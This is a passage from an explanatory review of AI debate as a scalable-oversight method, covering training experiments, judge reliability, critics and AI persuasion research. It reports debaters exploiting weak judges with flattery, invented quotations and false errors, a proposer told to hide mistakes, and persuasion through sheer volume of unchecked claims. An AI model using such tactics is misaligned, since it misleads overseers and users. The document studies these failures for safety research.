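Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge to see what happens when it depends more on the debaters. They turned off its step-by-step reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words, so it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. The proposer exploited this judge faster than the ordinary one. Adding a critic slowed the decline in accuracy, and adding a rebuttal from the proposer, which earned the same reward r as the solution, slowed it further. The rebuttal brought accuracy close to that of the ordinary judge with a single critique.

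Adding a rebuttal did not help the ordinary judge, presumably because the critique alone had already kept it reliable. With the weakened judge, the critic relied on bluffs, inventing quotations or claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. A rebuttal lets the proposer expose such claims, although in practice its rebuttals were also full of capital letters and accusations. The judge still focused more on the mathematical details with rebuttals than without them.

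With the rebuttal, the weakened judge's MCC started lower than the ordinary judge's but declined at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more for final accuracy than the starting level. A mediocre judge can keep improving a model, though more slowly, as long as the judge doesn't get worse.

### Rewards against instructions

Training also overcame instructions to mislead. In one experiment, the proposer was prompted to hide a subtle mistake and give a wrong final answer. It complied at first and sometimes mentioned this plan in its solution. Accuracy started far lower than usual but reached a similar peak, because the proposer learned to ignore the prompt, apparently since solving the problem was an easier way to win votes than inventing a convincing error.

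The recovery happened with and without a critic, so it isn't evidence for debate in particular. Debate's advantages were again a higher peak and a more reliable judge. With the weakened judge and no critic, the proposer first learned to solve the problems and then to exploit the judge.

The researchers also told the critic to argue for whichever verdict was wrong. Under the weakened judge, it invented arithmetic errors, and training never corrected this. The judge believed many of these false claims, and its verdicts got worse, but the proposer's accuracy still peaked at about the same level. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test. Training can easily override a prompt, and a model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might behave differently.

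In the ordinary game the critic gains by attacking every solution. A natural alternative is to reward it for making the judge reach the right verdict, which requires known answers:

critic's reward = share of the judge's votes that match the truth

Kenton and colleagues trained a critic against a frozen judge, with the proposer also frozen, and the critic's reward rose only slowly. In a second experiment, they removed the judge and rewarded the critic for classifying solutions correctly, which it learned to do reasonably well. So the model could tell right solutions from wrong ones but had trouble convincing the judge. The researchers suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from or that the judge too rarely changed its initial verdict.

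The judge's instructions may add to the difficulty, because the judge has to decide whether the final answer is right, whatever the quality of the reasoning. A critic might prove that one step is invalid, but the answer could still be correct by luck, so the judge would have to solve the problem to be sure. The hope behind debate was that the judge would only need to check one disputed step. That would work for judging a written proof, since one invalid step is enough to reject it.

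### When wrong verdicts still train the proposer

Kenton and colleagues contrast their runs with a concurrent experiment in which the critic did exploit the judge, by raising spurious objections. That experiment used easier problems, which the starting model had largely mastered, and limited the debaters' reasoning to 768 tokens, which Kenton and colleagues think artificially weakened the model. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the proposer's accuracy on new problems kept rising. The published comparison comes from a single random seed, so it is more an illustration than a measurement.

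When training scores each attempt relative to others at the same problem, as in QED-Nano, a judge that is equally harsh on all of them does no harm. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem, four of them correct, and the judge's verdict is its majority vote. The table gives invented average rewards for three situations.

| | Reward for a correct attempt | Reward for a wrong attempt | Verdicts that are right | Correct attempts relative to the average |
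|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge is reliable | 0.90 | 0.30 | 8 of 8 | +0.30 |
| Critic exploits the judge | 0.30 | 0.05 | 4 of 8 | +0.125 |
| Proposer exploits the judge | 0.85 | 0.95 | 4 of 8 | −0.05 |

In the second row the judge rejects everything, so half its verdicts are wrong. Correct attempts still earn more than wrong ones, so the update makes them more probable. In the third row the judge accepts everything and is also wrong half the time, but wrong attempts earn slightly more because they contain more flattery or false confidence, so the update makes correct attempts less probable. Two judges with the same accuracy can therefore train a model in opposite directions. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, makes the same general point, that the judge only has to be informative on average for the proposer to improve.

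The second row has limits. If the critic becomes so persuasive that correct attempts earn 0.02 and wrong ones earn 0, about 85% of the correct attempts will receive no votes out of eight and look exactly like the wrong ones. Correct attempts still rank higher on average, but little signal remains. This is probably close to what happened in the runs without a word limit. The order could also reverse if the critic's tricks work better on correct solutions, for example because those are longer and have more steps to quibble over. Trainers could not detect this reversal from the judge's verdicts.

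### Does the critic need training?

Irving and colleagues' proposal depends on an opponent that improves along with the proposer. Training that opponent doubles the number of roles to balance and causes the exploitation that the word limit has to contain. A fixed critic, such as an existing model prompted to find flaws, would be simpler.

In preliminary runs with fixed critics, Kenton and colleagues did no better than with the judge alone. They conclude that training the critic alongside the proposer is essential. Arcadia Alignment compared fixed and optimised critics more systematically, but without training any models, and found no clear benefit from optimising the critic.

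Its researchers generated 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and had a weaker model score every pair. They then imitated training by selection, in a method called best-of-n. The proposer draws n of its solutions at random and keeps the one with the highest score. If the N solutions are ranked from worst to best, the chance of keeping the one in position k is:

(k / N)ⁿ − ((k − 1) / N)ⁿ

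With N = 50 and n = 10, the top solution has an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% if the proposer draws only one. The critic keeps the critique that lowers the solution's score the most. A fixed critic draws one critique, and an optimised critic draws ten. The researchers then checked how often the proposer's selected solution was correct.

The experiment used 28 difficult questions in programming, visual puzzles and Lean proofs, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both debaters. On the programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made the solutions more convincing but less accurate. Adding a fixed critic removed this effect. A fixed rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on Lean proofs. Optimising the critique or the rebuttal made almost no difference on average.

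The selected solution depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a correct solution scores 0.8 and a wrong one 0.7 after a typical critique, but 0.5 and 0.1 after the most damaging critique. The optimised critic widens the gap from 0.1 to 0.4, but the proposer would have chosen the correct solution anyway. A better critic improves the outcome only on questions where a typical critique leaves a wrong solution with the higher score.

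On five of the ten programming questions, the optimised critic helped, usually by finding an input on which the program fails. One program used a formula for the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a small network. The weaker critique tried the case of two points attached to a centre, calculated an answer of 6, and noted that the formula also gives 6. The stronger critique claimed that the right answer was 4, so the formula was wrong, and the judge's confidence in the program fell from 0.59 to 0. The right answer is 5, because the first step reaches one of the points and getting from there to the other takes four steps on average. The judge was right that the formula was wrong, but it relied on a false claim that it could have refuted with a short calculation. On another question, no critique contained a working counterexample, and optimising the critic made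 the results worse.

Arcadia Alignment describes its result as inconclusive, and the sample is too small to exclude a useful effect. Generating the debates with rebuttals cost about $500 per question. If the effect of optimising the critic varied between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, an average over 28 questions would have a standard error of nearly 4 points. At the usual significance threshold, an experiment of this size would more often than not miss a true effect smaller than about 7 points. DeepMind's whole gain from debate was 2 points. Stronger selection also adds noise, because the result depends on fewer critiques. With ten draws from the 50 critiques, there is a 65% chance that the one used is among the five most damaging.

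The designs differ in ways that could reconcile the results:

- Selection only chooses among solutions that the starting model already writes. Over many training steps, a proposer can learn habits that work against a particular fixed critic on every question, and a critic that keeps learning can respond to them. According to Arcadia Alignment, Gao and colleagues found that accuracy and win rate follow a similar curve under selection and reinforcement learning, but that reinforcement learning travels further along it.
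- Arcadia's fixed critic was the same model as the proposer, with orders never to concede. It was therefore already a capable opponent. It had to write without hidden reasoning, though, so it sometimes raised objections and then withdrew them, which probably made the judge distrust it.
- Arcadia's main judge gave a one-word answer and took its score from the probability of "yes". Letting it reason first changed little on the programming questions.

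Most plausibly, a fixed critic is enough under light optimisation but becomes less useful once the proposer learns to get past it. Arcadia Alignment raises the same possibility. The evidence that fixed critics become less useful is thin, because Kenton and colleagues give no figures for their runs with fixed critics and call those runs preliminary. A direct test would train the same proposer against a frozen copy of the initial critic and against one that keeps learning, with several seeds each.

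In a follow-up by one of Arcadia's contributors, averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques of a solution raised accuracy a great deal, while picking the most damaging critique added little except on programming questions with rebuttals. DeepMind's method used one critique per solution when training the proposer. Using several critiques with fewer votes each might give a better reward for a similar amount of judging, though nobody in these studies trained a model that way.

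### Which critics help which judges

A critic can improve the reward only if it tells the judge something the judge didn't know. Elasky and colleagues tested when this happens, using five pairings of a stronger debating model with a weaker judge on programming problems and visual puzzles. They measured the accuracy of the judge's verdicts but did not train on them. Debate beat consultancy in three pairings.

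Two conditions held in those three pairings and failed in the other two: the critic was better at telling correct answers from wrong ones than the judge was when it read the answer alone, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. When judges in the three successful pairings reached the right verdict, they had done some checking of their own in at least 78% of the transcripts reviewed, whatever the format. In the pairing of gpt-oss-120B with gpt-oss-20B, that share fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one.

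Elasky and colleagues hypothesize that whether a pairing gains depends on how the critic compares with the judge. It isn't enough for the debating model to be better at checking answers than at producing them, since this was true in every pairing, including the two that failed. They tested only five pairings, and they can't fully separate their explanation from general ability because the most capable pairings were also the ones that gained.

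A later update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), added mathematics problems and reported a gain over consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and task. The scores below are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect answers. A judge that always agreed with a proposer who is right 60.8% of the time would be 60.8% accurate but have a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

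| Task | Debaters and judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
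| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

How much debate appears to help depends on the baseline. DeepMind compared debate with a judge that read only the solution, which corresponds to the "answer alone" column. Against that baseline, debate clearly helped in four of the eight rows. In the gpt-oss mathematics row, debate beat consultancy only because the consultant's extra advocacy made the judge worse. In the last row, the judge did better without any debate.

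The update also casts doubt on the second condition, because a judge can write out a check and still agree with whatever the critic concluded. For the stronger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of the difference may arise because critics err on harder questions, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was mostly rubber-stamping the critic's opinion.

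In these experiments, the judge could reasonably copy the critic, because the critic was free to agree with the proposer and was not rewarded for opposing it. One commenter objected that this was a grader with extra scaffolding, not an adversarial debate. In training, however, a critic that is rewarded with 1 − r learns to object to everything, as DeepMind's did, so its opinion no longer indicates whether the solution is correct. A judge that had relied on that opinion would then have to assess the arguments.

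Elasky and colleagues hope to train with a reward that keeps agreement informative. The debaters would have opposed rewards when they disagree and no reward when they agree, except that both would be penalised for agreeing on a wrong answer. A critic would then not need to invent objections to a good solution. But the penalty depends on someone recognising that the agreed answer is wrong, and the judge would have heard no objection to it. If the judge missed the error, the debaters would not be penalised for keeping quiet about it.

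Trainers could also replace the single judge with a panel, hoping that different judges have different weaknesses. Carro and colleagues tested panels of three to seven judges without any training. For people, a vote weighted by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. For language models, no way of combining the judges significantly improved accuracy, and larger panels were no better. When copies of one model discussed a debate, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than incorrect ones. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern, which is some reason to try them in training. The debaters would then be looking for arguments that fool most of the panel, and Carro and colleagues didn't test how hard those are to learn.

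## Debates on questions with no agreed answer

A panel of judges can average out its members' mistakes on a mathematics problem because the problem has one right answer, but many tasks don't have one. Kenton and colleagues say that a model's verdict is the only practical reward for some tasks, including those involving writing quality, matters of taste and open-ended research. They expect people's values to enter through the design of the debate rules and audits of the results, not through verdicts on individual answers, but someone still has to decide what the judge should reward.

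### Facts and weights

Suppose a city can build a tram line or a bus lane. Two judges agree that, out of 10, the tram scores 8 for speed and 4 for cost, where a higher score means cheaper, and that the bus lane scores 5 and 8. The first judge gives speed a weight of 0.7 and cost 0.3, and the second does the reverse. Their totals are:

| | Weight of 0.7 on speed | Weight of 0.3 on speed |
|---|---|---|
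| Tram | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Bus lane | 5.9 | 7.1 |

A debater defending the tram should win before the first judge and lose before the second. The reward is well defined in both cases, but training with the first judge would teach a model to recommend trams, while training with the second would teach it to recommend bus lanes. Neither judge has made a mistake that an opposing debater could expose, so a more capable judge would not remove the disagreement.

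The judges could also be wrong about the facts. Suppose measurements show that the tram deserves only 6 for speed. The first judge's total for the tram falls to 5.4, below the bus lane's 5.9, so that judge had picked the wrong option by their own standards. A debater can correct this mistake by citing the measurements, which also provide a label for the log loss.

Trainers can sometimes ask a question whose answer doesn't depend on the weights. With the original scores, the tram is better for anyone who gives speed a weight above 4/7, or about 0.57. Both judges can accept that claim as true, and debaters can argue about it like any other factual claim. The city still has to choose the weight. This approach is harder to use when people disagree about which criteria to count, such as noise or the effect on local shops, because each new criterion changes the threshold.

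### Disputed facts and prior beliefs

Judges' strong opinions can interfere with their decisions even when a question has a factual answer. Michael and colleagues warned that their results might not hold for political, ethical or ideologically charged issues, because their judges began each debate with no strong view.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested judges who did have such views. Its 121 claims about COVID-19 had expert labels based on journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. The researchers recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question them. In a consultancy, one copy argued for an assigned side, which was correct about half the time.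 Each format had 448 sessions.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate added about 7 points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. The gains that the paper's abstract attributes to debate, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptical ones, are the final gaps between debate and consultancy. The 4.7-point gap is not statistically significant (p = 0.2), so the evidence that debate beats consultancy comes mainly from the mainstream judges.

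Their advantage came from keeping answers that were already right. Mainstream judges who started with a wrong answer corrected it in about 43% of debates and 42% of consultancies. Those who started with a right answer abandoned it in 13% of debates and 36% of consultancies. As in other studies with assigned consultants, this comparison favours debate, though a lone proposer in training may also defend a wrong answer.

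Confident judges were harder to correct. Debate changed the minds of 62% of judges who started out wrong with low confidence, but only 33% of those who were wrong with high confidence. Carro and colleagues also found that judges who began with less confidence benefited more. After a debate, the judges' stated confidence was only slightly more accurate than always reporting 50%, with a Brier score of 0.231 compared with 0.25 (lower is better). After consultancy, their score was 0.335.

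In the conference version of the study, which adds claims about climate change, debate scored 4 to 10 points higher than consultancy across the two topics. Experts could label every claim on both topics, so debate helped people with opposing views on questions of fact. The tram question also needs a substitute for the correct answer.

### A judge trained on preferences

The most direct substitute for an agreed answer is a record of which option people preferred. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (Sukovic and Radanovic, 2024) builds a debate reward from such records. Its model chooses doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. The data came from the hospital records of 18,585 patients.

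For each decision, one debater defends the treatment chosen by the model in training. The other defends the choice of a baseline model that was trained only on clinical results. The debaters take turns revealing measurements from the patient's record, six out of 44 in total. The judge, a small neural network, sees only those six and gives each treatment a score J. It learns from pairs of treatments in which one is marked as preferred:

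judge's loss = −ln σ(J(preferred) − J(other))

Kirchner and colleagues' verifier had the same loss, with "correct" in place of "preferred". The model that chooses the treatment then receives:

reward = (1 − λ) × clinical reward + λ × 5 × debate result

The debate result is 1 if the judge scores the model's treatment higher than the baseline's, −1 if lower, and 0 if the scores are equal. The clinical reward is 15 if the patient survives and −15 if the patient dies, with smaller amounts before then for changes in organ function. The number λ sets how much the judge's opinion counts. At λ = 0.25, winning a debate adds 1.25 to the reward and the patient's survival adds 11.25. At λ = 0.5, winning adds 2.5 and survival adds 7.5.

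On records the models had not seen, the judge strongly preferred the debate-trained models' treatments to the baseline's, and the debate-trained models' estimated performance was only slightly lower. Sukovic and Radanovic found a trade-off between the judge's preference and estimated performance, so the choice of λ matters. They estimated performance from past records, without treating any patients.

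They also tested what an opponent contributes. The judge identified the preferred treatment 65% of the time when shown six random measurements, and nearly 90% of the time when trained debaters chose the measurements to support that treatment. The researchers then froze these debaters and trained new opponents to argue for the other treatment. The judge's accuracy stayed at about 85% with debaters that had trained against an opponent, but fell to 38%, worse than guessing, with a debater that had trained without one. Evidence that persuades a judge when nobody replies may therefore be easy to refute.

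Sukovic and Radanovic assumed that a person would always prefer what the clinician did to a randomly chosen alternative. Nobody had stated these preferences. They acknowledge that real raters would disagree with one another.

Suppose that in the tram example, 60 of 100 residents share the first judge's weights and 40 share the second's. A judge trained on their choices learns to score the tram higher, because residents prefer it in 60% of comparisons. If the debate result depends only on which score is higher, the side arguing for the tram gets a reward of 1 every time, just as it would if all 100 residents preferred the tram.

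The trainers could instead average the residents' scores. The bus lane would then win by 6.38 to 6.16, because the minority prefers it by 1.9 points while the majority prefers the tram by only 0.9. Counting votes and averaging scores are both defensible, though averaging assumes that a point means the same to every resident. The trainers have to choose between the two rules themselves, because no amount of preference data can show which one to use.

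### Rubrics scored by a model

A rubric is a written list of criteria, each worth a number of points. A model checks an answer against each criterion, and the reward is:

reward = points for the criteria met / total points available

Rubrics make the weights explicit. A rubric that gives 7 points for speed and 3 for cost reflects the first judge's priorities, and a resident who disagrees can see this and object before training begins. The reward then measures agreement with whoever wrote the rubric, to the extent that the model applies it correctly.

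Debates are often judged on how well the debaters argue. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), a jury of AI models assessed 60 debates between different models. The rules required debaters to address every major opposing argument, compare the importance of the two sides' points, and avoid contradicting themselves. Unanswered arguments counted as conceded, and style did not count. The jury's verdicts were used for evaluation, not to train the debaters.

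These rules describe good debating, which is possible on either side of the tram question. Debaters can also exploit them. If one debater raises twelve brief objections and the other has room to answer only eight, the remaining four count as conceded, whatever their merit. A debater trained on this rubric would probably learn to raise as many objections as possible.

The researchers had no ground truth or human experts to validate the jury's decisions, so they based their main conclusion, that models are overconfident about winning, on arithmetic. When a model debates a copy of itself, its chance of winning has to be 50%, so a higher average estimate must be wrong. This checks the debaters' confidence but not the rubric, because the two copies' win rates would still add up to 100% if the jury consistently rewarded padding.

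Rubrics have worked better in mathematics, where QED-Nano's grader used marking schemes, but city planning has no agreed standard for judging whether a rubric is valid.

### A stronger judge as a stand-in for truth

For tasks without a checkable answer, Kenton and colleagues suggest training a small proposer, critic and judge, and holding back a more powerful judge to evaluate the result. The objective used in training stays the same, and the new measure is:

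estimated accuracy = share of the proposer's answers that the stronger judge accepts

Because the stronger judge supplies no reward, the proposer isn't trained to exploit it. If the training reward kept rising while the measure based on the stronger judge fell, trainers would have reason to suspect that the proposer was exploiting the weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues have not tested the idea.

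*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* did not clearly show that stronger models give better verdicts. After reading a debate, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B 70.7%. Instructions made a bigger difference. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 78.5% when the researchers told it to judge as a particular participant would, with that person's background and beliefs, and the debaters knew this.

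GPT-4o, when prompted to adopt a person's outlook, was better than people at checking facts but reproduced their opinions poorly. After debates, it gave the same verdict as the human judge 66.1% of the time, compared with the roughly 61% expected of two judges who are right 70% and 78% of the time and make unrelated errors. A model told to adopt someone's outlook is therefore doubtful evidence of what that person would decide, at least with GPT-4o and prompts of this kind.

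A held-out judge can also share the training judge's priorities. If both give speed a weight of 0.7, a proposer that always recommends the tram will look 100% accurate, although four in ten residents in the earlier example would be right to object. Agreement between judges can mislead, as it did when proof graders from different companies missed the same errors. Human experts eventually found those errors, but experts reviewing the tram recommendation would find only that other people have different priorities.

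### Predicting a person's final opinion

Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) proposes a different game. A predictor estimates what a person will think about a question after hearing the arguments. An adversary supplies the arguments one at a time, and the predictor revises its estimate after each. At the end, the person states an opinion. If h is the probability the person finally gives to "yes" and q is the predictor's estimate at some point, the losses can be written as:

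predictor's loss = −h ln q − (1 − h) ln(1 − q)

adversary's loss = −|q after the argument − q before it|

The predictor tries to make a correct prediction about the person, and the adversary tries to change it. The name comes from prediction markets, where the price of a bet changes as traders bring in new information.

Suppose a resident likes the idea of a tram, and the predictor's initial estimate is 0.8. The adversary brings up maintenance costs. The predictor lowers its estimate to 0.3 because it predicts that these costs will put the resident off, and the adversary receives a reward of 0.5. After enough similar cases, the predictor starts at 0.3, and the same argument earns no reward. Ideally, training continues until the adversary can find no argument that changes the estimate. Trainers can then use the predictor's initial estimate as the answer without running the debate.

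This adversary can argue in either direction, whereas a debater with an assigned side would have to keep defending it. If the adversary misleads the predictor with one argument, it can gain more reward by exposing the trick with the next. A predictor that anticipates the exposure will not change its prediction in response to the misleading argument.

Neither loss uses a correct answer, so the method applies to questions of value as easily as to questions of fact. The method also gives a plausible meaning to "the right answer for this person", which is what they would think after hearing the best arguments on all sides. The two judges in the tram example would still have different final opinions, so trainers would have to choose whose opinion to predict or a rule for combining them.

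The method fails when the final opinion is mistaken, such as when a person who has heard every available argument still gives a false claim a probability of 0.9.

| Predictor's estimate | Predictor's loss |
|---|---|
| 0.9, matching the person | 0.33 |
| 0.1, closer to the truth | 2.08 |

When the person is mistaken, training pushes the predictor to repeat the mistake. The adversary has no reason to correct it, because a sound argument that the person doesn't follow won't change their final opinion, so a good predictor will ignore it too. Giving the person more time to investigate may not help. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues report that people who researched an AI system's answers online became more confident in those answers even when they were wrong.

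Hubinger's post is a theoretical proposal and includes no training runs. Its central assumption is that people's opinions improve as they hear more arguments, which experiments could test.

### Persuading people and being right

Market making uses a person's final opinion as the target, and debate does much the same when a human judge's verdict is the reward. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, call this a fundamental tension in debate, because an incentive to persuade the judge doesn't always serve the truth.

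Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, show how large the difference between persuaders can be. In their main experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The persuaders were AI models, members of the public, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The researchers compared each shift in opinion with the shift after a neutral chat on another topic.

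AI models moved opinions by an average of 13.9 points, while elite debaters moved them by 8.3. Of the people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI model. The debaters then spent about eight hours studying how the AI model argued and practising against it, but did not become significantly more persuasive.

The AI models' advantage came mostly from how much they wrote. They wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the models to messages of human length at human speed, the models made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters.

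Whether the claims were true made little difference. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Listeners also barely noticed falsehoods, as the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. The researchers did not assign accurate and inaccurate claims at random, so these figures show only an association. Even so, they are strong evidence against using a shift in opinion as a measure of truth. Training a model on that reward would encourage it to make more claims, with little incentive to check them.

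The effects also faded. Among people who rated the policies again five to ten months later, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is a problem for market making, because a predictor trained on opinions at the end of a conversation would mostly learn to predict changes that don't last. Waiting months to score each prediction would give a better target but make training very slow.

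### Does an equal opponent solve the problem?

Hackenburg and colleagues' persuaders all spoke unopposed, as consultants do. Supporters of debate can reply that an equally persuasive opponent would cancel out skill and volume, so the judge would decide on the merits.

Several of the experiments support this for questions with a known answer. Arnesen and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants did not. In their 2024 tests, Kenton and colleagues also found that stronger debaters made judges more accurate, though by less than earlier studies had reported. With the sepsis records, evidence withstood a reply only when the agent presenting it had been trained against an opponent.

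If two debaters are equally persuasive and the judge can't tell true claims from false ones, the debate will probably end in a tie. The honest debater can gain an advantage only by showing that the other side's claims are wrong. The debaters in the COVID-19 study seldom did this directly. Two models that classified their tactics both detected conflicting evidence in about 67% of cases, but attempts to point out an inconsistency or fallacy in only 7% to 8%.

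Refuting a claim also tends to take longer than making it. Suppose each debater has 300 words, a false claim takes 15 words and a convincing refutation takes 45. The dishonest debater can make 20 claims, and the honest one can refute six. On Hackenburg and colleagues' evidence, equal word limits should remove much of the difference in persuasiveness, but they don't remove this imbalance. Requiring debaters to rest their case on one disputed claim, as recursive debate does, would remove it. Free-form debate has no such requirement, and Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) examine how far it can serve as a method of oversight in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

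The judge must also be able to use what the opponent provides. Elasky and colleagues found that debate improved on consultancy specifically when the weaker judge was above a certain level of ability. So an equal opponent may protect a capable judge from persuasion but do little for one who can't follow the exchange.

In a successful debate on the tram question, where both debaters argued equally well and the facts were not in dispute, the first judge would still prefer the tram by 6.8 to 5.9 and the second would still prefer the bus lane by 7.1 to 5.2. A good opponent would keep either judge from being talked out of their own priorities, but would not give them a shared objective. Arguably it shouldn't, because an AI system that reliably persuaded people to adopt one set of weights would be exercising a great deal of political influence.

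The evidence for equal opponents doesn't cover questions with no agreed answer. Hackenburg and colleagues studied policy questions, but without opponents, and the debate experiments used questions with known answers. A test could combine the two by having people state their priorities, read a debate about a policy between two equally capable models, and give a verdict. Researchers could then check whether the verdict fits the stated priorities, whether it changes when a stronger model takes over one side, and whether the person still agrees with it months later.
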